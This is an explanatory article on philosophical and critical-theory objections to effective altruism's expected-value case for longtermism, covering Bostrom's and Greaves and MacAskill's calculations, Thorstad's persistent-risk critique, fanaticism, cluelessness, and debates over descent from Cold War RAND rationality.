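# Critical-theory critiques of effective altruism's expected-value reasoning

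## The expected-value argument for protecting the far future

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford, and much of its early work compared charities that prevent disease in poor countries. A large part of the movement has since turned to longtermism, which *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry most about existential risks, and many of them rank advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the most serious. An existential risk, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used definition has it, threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic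 loss of its potential for desirable development.

Max Horkheimer and his colleagues at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, known as the Frankfurt School, began critical theory in the 1930s. Critical theorists examine ideas together with the social order those ideas serve, and they aim to change that order. Writers in this tradition, or in left traditions close to it, object to effective altruists' reasoning as well as their conclusions. They call the reasoning instrumental (concerned with efficient means to ends that nobody examines), technocratic (suited to rule by experts over questions that citizens should settle) and ideological (part of what keeps an unjust order in place). Some trace the reasoning to Cold War decision science or to positivism, the doctrine that only the methods of science yield knowledge, while the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile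 Torres trace it to eugenics.

What they are attacking is a way of ranking causes by expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV(a) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i if someone takes action a, and vᵢ is the value of that outcome. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives saved. Decision theorists derive a rule of this kind from axioms about consistent preference, but it appeals to someone choosing between charities for the simpler reason that it puts a sure small benefit and an unlikely large one on the same scale.

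### The premises

The longtermist argument needs four premises.

1. People count equally whenever they live, and a future with more good lives in it is better.
2. There may be vastly many future people.
3. People alive now can change how likely it is that those future people exist, or how well they live.
4. One should choose the action with the highest expected value.

If all four hold, an action that slightly improves the prospects of the far future will often beat the best available way of helping people today.

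In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend the core of premise 1, that "the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens." Few philosophers dispute this. The second half of the premise is more contested, because someone can believe that a woman born in 2500 will matter as much as a woman alive today without believing that the world loses something if nobody is born in 2500. Philosophers with "person-affecting" views accept the first claim but deny the second, since extinction leaves nobody worse off for never having existed. Such questions belong to population ethics, a field that the philosopher Alice Crary, one of effective altruism's best-known critics, rejects as a whole.

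How much follows also depends on how strong the thesis is. On the weak version, the far future is one important priority among several, and a person could accept this while giving most of her money to hospitals. Strong longtermism, which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), is the view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. The argument for this view requires numerical estimates.

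### Bostrom's sums

The idea behind the numbers goes back at least to Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was far greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third destroys all the history still to come. He believed most people see the greater difference between the first two. Bostrom (2013) quotes the passage in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* and then tries to estimate how much greater the difference between the two wars is.

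Bostrom begins with biological humans who never leave Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives in expectation, which matches Bostrom's figure.

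Bostrom's larger estimate includes software minds. It uses a lower bound from his 2003 paper of 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience for emulated brains, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Greaves and MacAskill summarise that paper as arguing that total utilitarians, who want the largest sum of well-being, should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In 2013, Bostrom gave the bound only a 1% chance of being correct and imagined reducing risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. Multiplying these figures gives 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom states the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is one ten-billionth of what his own inputs give.

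His error of ten orders of magnitude does not change his conclusion, which is a little disturbing because it means that the size of the future determines the result and the other inputs hardly matter.

Bostrom is cautious about what follows from these calculations, writing only that one "might" argue from them that the tiniest reduction in existential risk matters more than the certain saving of a billion lives. He recommends maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, a rule he calls maxipok, but he presents it as a rule of thumb for altruists and notes that there are other moral ends. He defines existential catastrophe broadly. It includes what he calls permanent stagnation, in which humanity might survive for a billion years but never come close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature.

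### Greaves and MacAskill's case

Greaves and MacAskill try to reach the same conclusion with smaller numbers. Their paper circulated in 2021 and became the second chapter of the 2025 volume; the figures below come from the 2021 version. Their main thesis concerns the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society or a donor spends money that isn't restricted to a particular cause, or how a graduate chooses a career. In those decisions, they claim, an option can be close to the best overall only if it is also close to the best for the far future, which starts about a century from now, and the good it does there will be many times the good it does sooner. They mean expected benefits, judged on the information available at the time of choice.

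They use insecticide-treated bednets as the benchmark for helping people now. Saving a life with bednets costs about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. To establish the thesis, they need at least one way of spending $100 whose long-run expected benefit is many times greater.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of many decisions fade until nothing predictable remains, but they deny that this is true of all decisions. They argue that an action has lasting effects if it changes the odds of the world entering a "persistent state", a condition that the world, once in it, tends to stay in for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest case. Another could be rule by a superintelligent AI with fixed goals, whether it seized power itself or a dictator handed power to it.

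They then estimate how many lives $100 would save in expectation, using three estimates of the number of future beings. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years and that no digital minds ever exist.

| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
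| Pandemic preparedness | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the lowest estimate, only spending on AI safety does more good than spending on bednets. This is awkward, because the AI figure has the least evidence behind it. The asteroid figure rests on survey costs and impact frequencies, but Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century, which is cautious next to the 1–10% they report from expert judgment. They also assume, based only on their own judgment, that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply that the spending would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000.

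The 10²⁴ column has a different weakness. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01% credence in humans filling the Milky Way alone adds 10³² lives to the expected total. When scenarios differ by so many orders of magnitude, the largest one given any credence dominates the total. They include the smaller estimates because they share the concern that the argument would otherwise depend on tiny credences in science-fictional futures.

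They defend their moral premises better than critics sometimes allow. Someone with a person-affecting view may not be troubled by extinction, but an AI dictatorship would leave a huge population living badly, and improving those lives is good on most theories. They argue that risk aversion makes a person keener to prevent catastrophe. The only moral assumption they call near-essential is that well-being does not lose value merely because it comes later. They also don't think the argument is only for consequentialists, who judge acts solely by outcomes. Where the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is modest and no serious moral constraint stands in the way, they say, most other theories will also require a near-best option. They deny that a good long-run result could then have justified the guillotine in revolutionary France, because constraints against atrocity are close to absolute and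 there is almost always another way to achieve the same good.

They list the cost-effectiveness numbers, cluelessness, and fanaticism as the weakest points of their own argument. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, add that the standard case concerns only small sets of risks and choices, so it supports a minimal longtermism, well short of a doctrine that would reorganise all of life around the far future.

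### One grant, two answers

An example shows what philosophers dispute in this argument. Suppose a foundation has $800,000. If it buys bednets, it will save 200 people at $4,000 a life, and we can treat that as certain. It could instead fund research that lowers the chance of human extinction this century by one in ten billion. This is a modest effect by longtermist standards, since Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply a reduction eighty times as large for the same money.

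If 10¹⁶ people will live in the future, the research saves an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁰ lives, or one million, which is five thousand times as many as the bednets save.

Now suppose that 10¹⁰ people live in each century and that every century carries a 20% risk of extinction. If humanity survives the present century, it has an 80% chance of surviving the next one, a 64% chance of surviving the next two, and so on. The expected number of further centuries is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, or 4. That makes 4 × 10¹⁰ future lives, and the research is worth four lives, or five if the lives of the present century also count as at stake. The bednets are worth about fifty times as much.

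The two answers differ in how long they assume humanity can expect to last once this century's danger is past, but they share the same ethics and the same estimate of the research's effect. At ten billion lives a century, 10¹⁶ lives take a million centuries, and humanity can expect to last that long only if its extinction risk is around one in a million per century. The two uses of the money have equal expected value at a risk of about half a percent per century.

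### Persistent risk

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a co-editor of the 2025 volume, makes the most damaging version of this objection without drawing on the Frankfurt School. His paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), which the journal *Ethics* published a year later as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, starts with Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives. Bostrom's calculation works only if a 10⁻⁸ cut in risk gives humanity a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving the entire billion years, or ten million centuries. At a constant risk r per century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. For that chance to reach 10⁻⁸ over ten million centuries, r has to be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many longtermists put the risk for the present century at 15 to 20%, so the seemingly negligible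 reduction requires cutting risk per century about a hundred-thousandfold and keeping it there.

This objection is fair against Bostrom, who multiplies by the number of lives that *could* be lived as though it were the expected number. It is weaker against Greaves and MacAskill, who refer throughout to the expected number of future beings and so formally allow for later disasters. But they then need to give a reason to think the expected number is large.

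Thorstad's second complaint concerns dangers from other sources, since someone saved from a plague can still die in a nuclear war. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had assessed a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of a biological extinction event by 1%, and one of their three models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a 20% risk per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, or to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the programme lowers biological risk only in the present century. He compares these figures with a benchmark of about $100 for good work in global health.

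In a companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, he shows that the more dangerous someone believes the world to be, the less she gains by getting it through one more century. This should trouble anyone who campaigns on alarming probabilities. If every century has the same risk r and the same value v, the value of the whole future is v(1 − r)/r. That is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20% and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. Assuming that later centuries will be better than ours helps, but not enough. Even if value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth less than five present centuries when the risk is 20%.

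Thorstad thinks the longtermist's best reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The hypothesis is that risk is high now because humans have acquired dangerous technology before learning to control it, and that it will fall to a very low level if they last long enough to learn. The reply works if the hypothesis is true. If the 20% risk in the example continued for ten more centuries and then dropped permanently to one in a million, the research would be worth over a hundred thousand lives. However, Thorstad finds the hypothesis poorly supported.

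Even if such a low risk is unlikely, the foundation only has to give it some weight. Suppose it is 99% sure that risk will stay at 20% forever and gives a 1% chance to a risk of one in a million. The expected value of the research is then 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about ten thousand lives, so the research again has the higher expected value. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the movement's online forum, makes a similar point. It follows the philosopher Nick Beckstead in arguing that, given how little anyone knows, it would be overconfident to put the chance of surviving a billion years either very high or very low.

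Thorstad's models also treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, so they leave out a long-lasting AI dictatorship. The margin in the pessimistic world depends on how much risk the money removes. With Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures in place of the example's one in ten billion, and 20% risk in every century, $100 spent on reducing risk saves 0.04 future lives, compared with 0.025 lives if spent on bednets. A slightly lower estimate of what $1 billion can achieve would reverse that ranking. Persistent risk therefore removes the astronomical margin but does not settle which use of the money saves more lives.

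### Tiny probabilities

A drawback of the reply from uncertainty is that it relies on very small probabilities. In the foundation's revised calculation, more than 99.9% of the value comes from a scenario that the foundation gives a 1% chance, and even then the money has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of making a difference.

Christian Tarsney reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), which PhilPapers, the main bibliography of academic philosophy, lists among the key objections. Tarsney questions how well we can predict the effects of our actions on the far future. Later events may cancel whatever difference a person makes today, and the further off the benefit, the more chances there are for that to happen. In his simple models of this problem, longtermism holds up well for someone who just maximises expected value. On some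 reasonable empirical assumptions, however, it does so only because of minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

Decision theorists use the term "fanaticism" for preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to a certain moderate good whenever the expected value is higher. Most people recoil from this preference. If the foundation funds the research, 200 people who would have lived die of malaria, and almost certainly nobody gains.

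Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, whose 2020 argument Greaves and MacAskill summarise, connect the certain outcome to the very unlikely one by a series of small steps. Using the numbers of the example, a person with 200 lives for certain might be offered a 99% chance of 2,000 instead, then a 98.01% chance of 20,000, and so on, with each step multiplying the chance by 0.99 and the lives by ten. After about 2,300 steps the chance is below one in ten billion. A person who accepts every step, and who holds that if B is better than A and C is better than B then C is better than A, must prefer the last gamble to the certain 200. To avoid this conclusion, a person has to pick a step where no increase in the number of lives would make up for a slightly smaller chance. Beckstead and Thomas call that timidity. They show that it leads to extreme risk aversion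 in some cases, and that it makes choices depend on distant states of affairs that the choice cannot affect. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) examines the problems with rejecting fanaticism and concludes that accepting it is the better option.

The staircase argument shows that some prize would justify a one-in-ten-billion chance, but it doesn't show that this grant's prize is large enough. The prize at the last step is a number with about 2,300 digits, while 10¹⁶ has seventeen. Someone could therefore accept every step and still choose to save the 200.

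Greaves and MacAskill answer the charge of fanaticism by comparing the probabilities in their argument with everyday risks. People wear seat belts to guard against a risk of about one in a million, the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, and this is not considered fanatical. By their estimate, a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety would have a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe, which is about ten times higher. The comparison is less favorable for an individual. A $10,000 donation would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference, and they concede that hardly any everyday decision depends on so small a probability. They call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, and conclude only tentatively that it does not.

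### Cluelessness

All these calculations assume that the research lowers the risk. The cluelessness objection is that nobody can know even this, because an action's long-run effects are too numerous and obscure to estimate reliably.

The objection is not very strong in its simplest form. A trip to the shops changes who meets whom, which after enough generations changes which people exist. Some of those people will do great harm and others great good, but there is no reason to expect more of one than the other, so the possibilities plausibly cancel out in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill say that safety research, by contrast, has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to insist that it is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

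Greaves and MacAskill raise a harder case themselves. A longtermist in the Middle Ages would not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution and might well have spread Christianity by force. Today's longtermists may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that rational choice depends on the considerations a person has, and that she can reserve some probability for the ones she has not thought of. This seems right as an account of what would make the medieval longtermist rational, but it gives less assurance that she would do good.

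The argument faces a worse problem if the evidence does not support any exact probability. Suppose the foundation's research will either lower extinction risk by one in ten billion or, by speeding up some dangerous technology, raise it by the same amount. If the chance of success is 51%, the research has an expected value of 2% of a million lives, or 20,000, which is still far more than the bednets in the optimistic world. But if the evidence shows only that the chance of success is between 45% and 55%, the expected value could be anywhere from minus 100,000 lives to plus 100,000. One common rule for such ranges counts an option as better than another only if its expected value is higher at every point in the range, and here neither the research nor the bednets meets that condition.

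Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable range of expected values for AI safety work extends below the value of bednets. They calculate that it would do so only if one combined their smallest estimate of future lives, 10¹⁴, with a 0.001% chance of AI catastrophe and the assumption that $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that chance. They consider this combination unreasonable, but they also say that the issue is contentious and that the case is less clear when probabilities are imprecise. Their calculation covers only the possibility that the work helps too little. The work might also do harm, and that possibility is enough for the range to include negative values as well as positive ones.

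### Other objections from inside analytic philosophy

Even if the far future does come first, preventing extinction might not be the priority. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden make this argument in the 2025 volume. In *Summary thread*, Tremlett (2025) invited the volume's contributors to summarise their chapters, and Alexandrie's summary compares future losses with present ones. Extinction would eliminate 100% of present lives and 100% of future ones. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would also eliminate 10% of future lives if the population never recovered. The ratio of future to present losses would be the same in both cases, so on their framework preventing the smaller disaster is just as cost-effective. Extinction deserves special priority only if populations tend to recover from lesser disasters, which the population models Alexandrie and Eden examined do not guarantee.

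Thorstad, Tarsney, Alexandrie and Eden all argue over the inputs to the calculation. Thorstad says he grants expected-utility theory and a broadly consequentialist outlook so that he can argue from premises his opponents accept. He also lists the objections he is setting aside, and some of these dispute the terms of the calculation. Some philosophers doubt that making more happy people is good at all. Others deny that very small benefits to enormous numbers of people add up to a claim that can outweigh one person's life. Still others hold that people have pressing duties in the present, such as repairing past wrongs, that take precedence over any duty to promote the welfare of the far future.

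## Cold War rationality and its links to effective altruism

Some historians of science have given reasons to doubt the usual view among people who rank causes by expected value, that the method is plain good sense and could have arisen at any time. In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), Paul Erickson, Judy Klein, Lorraine Daston and colleagues describe an idea of rationality that took hold in the American human sciences after 1945, which they call Cold War rationality. In its summary of the project, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science dates this idea from the bombing of Hiroshima to the early 1980s and lists among its parts Bayesian decision theory, game theory, rational choice theory, systems analysis, operations research, laboratory work in social psychology and the planning of nuclear war.

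A critic who says that effective altruists inherited Cold War rationality has to show that their reasoning resembles it and how it reached them. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of inheritance, because two groups can arrive at the same arithmetic independently.

### The features of Cold War rationality

Erickson and colleagues describe this rationality as optimising, formal, algorithmic and mechanical.

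Cold War rationality is formal because it replaces a situation with a simplified model. The favourite model was the prisoners' dilemma, in which two prisoners decide separately whether to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent. *The historical contingency of rationality* (2014), Jeroen van Dongen's review of the book, recounts how social scientists applied the model in both laboratory experiments and war rooms.

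Cold War rationality is algorithmic because its rules are meant to cover every possible situation and give the same answer whoever applies them. A machine could follow such rules, and enthusiasts thought people should trust the rules with momentous decisions and exclude conscious judgement. The book's title refers to how reason, which includes judging when a rule does not fit the case, gave way to a rationality that only applies the rule.

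Optimisation is the most familiar part of Cold War rationality. The rational actor seeks the largest gain for the smallest loss, and the analyst turns each problem, from the Berlin airlift to factory output, into a quantity to maximise within a budget. Van Dongen adds that this ideal of rationality had no moral content.

These habits led to some odd research. At Harvard, Robert Freed Bales put three or four people in a room full of recording devices while an observer sorted everything they did into twelve categories, such as "Gives Opinion" and "Shows Tension". Bales concluded that all small groups pass through orientation, evaluation and control. His Air Force sponsors were impressed enough to hire him to standardise how they processed information. He believed his scheme could also describe how a crew watches the sky for enemy aircraft.

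Effective altruists fit part of this description well. Greaves and MacAskill's table of what $100 can do is formal and optimising, and it measures asteroids, plagues and AI in a single unit. But effective altruists try to benefit strangers and offer moral arguments for doing so, whereas the Cold War actor pursues his own advantage. Greaves and MacAskill also do not apply their rule mechanically, since they name fanaticism as a plausible reason to give it up.

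### What the axioms require and what they prove

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and added a proof about utility to the second edition in 1947. The proof concerns a person choosing between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. The modern version requires the person's preferences to meet four conditions.

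- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise to one that yields B with probability p and C otherwise.

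Take a donor whose possible outcomes run from saving nobody to saving 1,000 people. By continuity, each outcome x has a matching probability, u(x), at which she is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble with a chance u(x) of saving all 1,000 and otherwise nobody. Independence lets her replace every outcome in a complicated lottery with its matching gamble without changing how much she likes the whole. Any lottery L then boils down to one overall chance of saving the 1,000:

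U(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

She prefers whichever lottery makes that chance higher. The function u is her utility function, and the theorem shows that anyone who meets the four conditions chooses as if she were maximising its expected value.

This has the same form as the formula for expected value, but u(x) represents the donor's preferences and need not be proportional to the number of lives. Suppose she is indifferent between saving 200 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Her utility for saving 200 is then 0.5, even though 200 is a fifth of 1,000, and she violates no axiom. The foundation with $800,000 could likewise obey all four conditions and buy bednets, as long as it cares less than ten billion times as much about securing a future of 10¹⁶ lives as it does about saving 200 people now.

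Longtermists also need an ethical premise to get from consistent preferences to adding up lives. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for this step in 1955. He assumed that each member of a society and an impartial observer all obey the axioms, and that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. It follows that the observer ranks options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, so it doesn't settle whether adding happy people makes the world better.

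In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from people's choices, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken them as given. If someone would rather win $100 on rain than $100 on a dry day, she treats rain as more likely, and enough choices of this kind determine the probability she gives it. His central axiom, the sure-thing principle, is that when two acts have the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect the choice between them. A person whose choices satisfy this and his other axioms acts as if she had one exact probability for every event, including events that have never happened. This appeals to anyone who wants a probability for AI catastrophe, but the theorem guarantees only that a person's probabilities are consistent with one another, so two people can both satisfy the axioms when one puts the risk at 0.1% and the other at 50%.

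Savage's axioms are a poor foundation for the boldest longtermist calculations. Peter Fishburn later showed that the full set forces utility to have an upper limit. A strict follower of Savage therefore cannot be a "fanatic", someone who would give up a guaranteed moderate good for any chance, however small, of a large enough prize.

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, attacked the demand for exact probabilities in 1961. He imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if red is more likely than black, and the second only if the reverse is true. People who choose this way decline to act on a guess about the mix, much as a foundation might decline to act on a guess about whether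 its research will backfire.

### RAND's advice

RAND, which began as an Air Force project in 1945, tried to use the theory of rational choice to give advice. It paid von Neumann $200 a month for his ideas. Its analysts mainly used systems analysis. They named an objective, listed the combinations of equipment and tactics that might achieve it, modelled what each would cost and accomplish, and recommended the best. The axioms offer a justification for the last step, choosing the option with the highest score, but they don't help analysts decide what to score.

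In *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, Pradyumna Prasad and Jordan Schneider describe a first attempt at a plan for bombing the Soviet Union, which covered at least 400,000 configurations of bombs and bombers. The analysts looked for the most damage at the least cost. War planners found the result of little use because optimising for this single measure had led to misleading conclusions.

A 1954 study led by Albert Wohlstetter did much better. The Air Force kept nuclear bombers at 32 bases in Europe and Asia, and Wohlstetter's team found that low-flying Soviet planes could destroy them on the ground before radar gave any warning. The team recommended dispersing the bombers within the United States. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, resisted, but his superiors accepted the advice in full.

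In 1961 Robert McNamara took a group of RAND analysts with him to the Defense Department, where they budgeted by modelling the most cost-effective way to reach each goal. President Johnson imposed this system on nearly every executive agency in 1965. It is the part of RAND's work most like effective altruism, since charity evaluators also ask how much good a given sum will buy. A historian trying to trace effective altruism back to RAND might do best to follow cost-effectiveness analysis from those budget offices into public health.

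RAND's social scientists approached the Cold War differently from its mathematicians. In the mid-1950s each group built a simulation of it, and *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* uses archival records to compare the two. Players in the mathematicians' version used nuclear weapons several times. One game opened with both superpowers using hydrogen bombs, after which a third player, representing the Middle East, occupied them both. In the social scientists' far more realistic version, nobody used nuclear weapons. W. P. Davison, looking back on that game, wrote of a "sense of crushing responsibility" and noticed that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

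The records contain no explicit moral argument from either game, so the only evidence of the players' hesitation is what they did. The games also differed in several ways, which makes it hard to be sure what caused the restraint. Still, the episode is evidence against the popular picture of RAND's staff as Dr Strangeloves.

The social scientists also made a good point about method when they argued that the mathematicians' game still depended on judgement, which was hidden in the definitions of the variables. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for what spending on AI safety achieves is similarly a matter of judgement, though they say so openly.

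### Recht's newer history

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, covers much of the same material in *The Irrational Decision* (2026). His friend Henry Farrell, in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, compares it to Erickson and colleagues' book, but with more about statistics and operations research and less about economics. One of Recht's early cases is the search for the cheapest adequate diet. The solution cost under $40 a year and, according to Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. Researchers went on to apply linear programming, game theory and randomised trials to many other problems. Better algorithms helped engineers design faster computers, which could run more demanding algorithms. Recht follows the resulting outlook through to Steven Pinker and Nate Silver, who recommend probabilistic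 thinking as a guide to life.

Recht thinks calculation works in a "sweet spot", and the programmer Jeremy Kun (2026) lists the conditions in a mixed review. Success must have an unambiguous, measurable and stable definition, the people with a stake must agree that a mathematical answer is good enough, and the problem must take the form of an optimisation. Spending on bednets comes fairly close to meeting these conditions because researchers can compare deaths in villages with and without nets, but spending on AI safety does not, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from. Recht's test therefore separates two rows of Greaves and MacAskill's table that come from the same formula. A longtermist can reply that somebody still has to decide how much to spend on dangers outside the sweet spot, and that declining to estimate those dangers does not reduce them.

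Kun's main objection to Recht is that the academics who dreamed of a computational utopia in the 1960s and 1970s were mostly not the people who now use rationality as rhetoric, such as behavioural economists, medical boards and businessmen. He finds no evidence in the book of a direct connection between the two groups.

### Who claims the descent

Recht comes closest to claiming that effective altruists inherited Cold War rationality, though even he describes a general outlook. Kun lists effective altruists among the people Recht derides. The main example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and effective altruist donor convicted of fraud.

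Other writers connect the movement or its concerns with the Cold War in different ways. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argues that longtermists, afraid of advanced AI in authoritarian hands, have lobbied the White House to be more aggressive towards China. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, criticises the comparison between AI and nuclear war as a simple analogy that goes back to the early Cold War. *The view from outer space* (2024), an article on RAND and science fiction, is closer to critical theory. It takes from Hannah Arendt the worry that such fantasies excuse people from building a common world on earth, but its subject is Cold War America.

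*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 paper, suggests that people who worry about AI have gone wrong by departing from Cold War standards, which is almost the opposite of inheriting them. According to the paper, Cold War analysts of nuclear systems established how much risk society would accept from dangerous technology. AI companies and safety organisations have since argued for tolerances skewed by talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks.

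Alice Crary, whose critique of effective altruism draws most directly on critical theory, does not mention the Cold War in either of her essays on the movement. The full genealogy, from von Neumann's axioms through RAND to Oxford and AI safety, is pieced together from several writers, none of whom asserts all of it.

### What passed from one to the other

Some of the links are real. Effective altruists use the axioms that von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage made standard, and much of the dispute over fanaticism is about whether to keep them. AI researchers have also used these axioms to predict how advanced systems would behave. But economists and statisticians rely on them too, and few of these people are longtermists, so the axioms cannot explain what is distinctive about the movement.

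The work of Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist who helped inspire Dr Strangelove, is a more specific link. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he set out a table of possible outcomes for the United States, from two million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and 100 years of recovery. He wanted to show that some nuclear wars would be much worse than others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, cites the book in a proposal for deterring states from racing to build superintelligent AI. The citation shows that people worried about AI have drawn on Kahn, but the proposal concerns strategy between states and appeared some fifteen years after effective altruism took shape.

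Kahn's table also resembles Parfit's comparison of peace with two nuclear wars, because both men refused to treat catastrophe as a single unthinkable thing. But Kahn was interested in the range of wars that leave survivors, while Parfit cared most about whether anyone survived.

The sociologist Steve Fuller deliberately contrasts Kahn's approach with existential-risk thinking. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he says that Kahn wanted to know how to rebuild after a war that killed perhaps 25 to 50% of the world's population, and therefore which technologies to develop in advance. Fuller compares existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous outcome makes up for a very low probability, and prefers Kahn's approach. In an earlier IEET piece he calls the Cold War "the gold standard for this line of thought", meaning planning for disasters that kill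 many people but not everyone. The phrase could be misread as a claim that existential-risk thinking descends from the Cold War. Fuller is not neutral, since he favours bold innovation over precaution, and he asserts without argument that humans could not build anything capable of killing them all. Even so, his distinction between the two ways of thinking is sound.

The best-documented link is to RAND as an institution. Prasad and Schneider openly admire early RAND in an essay for *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism. They quote the historian David Hounshell, who wrote that RAND's aim "was nothing short of the salvation of the human race", which also describes what many longtermists think they are doing. Prasad and Schneider praise RAND's hiring, steady funding and freedom to contradict the Air Force, but they never mention the utility axioms.

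People and money have also moved between effective altruism and RAND. Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in 2022, had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, has since made grants to RAND for work on emerging technology. These links came a decade or more after effective altruism took shape, too late to show where its members got their ideas, and if anything they show effective altruists influencing RAND.

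### Older and rival ancestors

Scholars who study the history of existential risk give it other starting points. SJ Beard and Émile Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace ideas about natural human extinction to the late nineteenth century and date the research field to the past two decades. They say the field's first wave came from transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits, and its second from longtermism. Thomas Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, goes back to the Enlightenment. By then, geologists had discovered a catastrophic past, demographers had begun to treat humanity as a precarious species, and probability theory had made it possible to estimate distant dangers.

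Hostile critics also begin their histories of effective altruism somewhere other than RAND. Mollie Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* (2023) calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and finds its origins in an online subculture around Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Tyler Harper's *Elites Against Extinction* (2021) puts British eugenicists near the beginning.

The main ideas in the longtermist argument are also older than RAND. Blaise Pascal weighed a small chance of an infinite reward in the seventeenth century. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham proposed measuring pleasures and pains by their intensity, duration, certainty and other properties, and adding them up over everyone affected. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), argued that when someone lives does not affect the value of their happiness. He also thought a population should grow until its size multiplied by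 its average happiness is as large as possible. These two claims amount to premise 1 of the longtermist argument, including the disputed half about adding more people.

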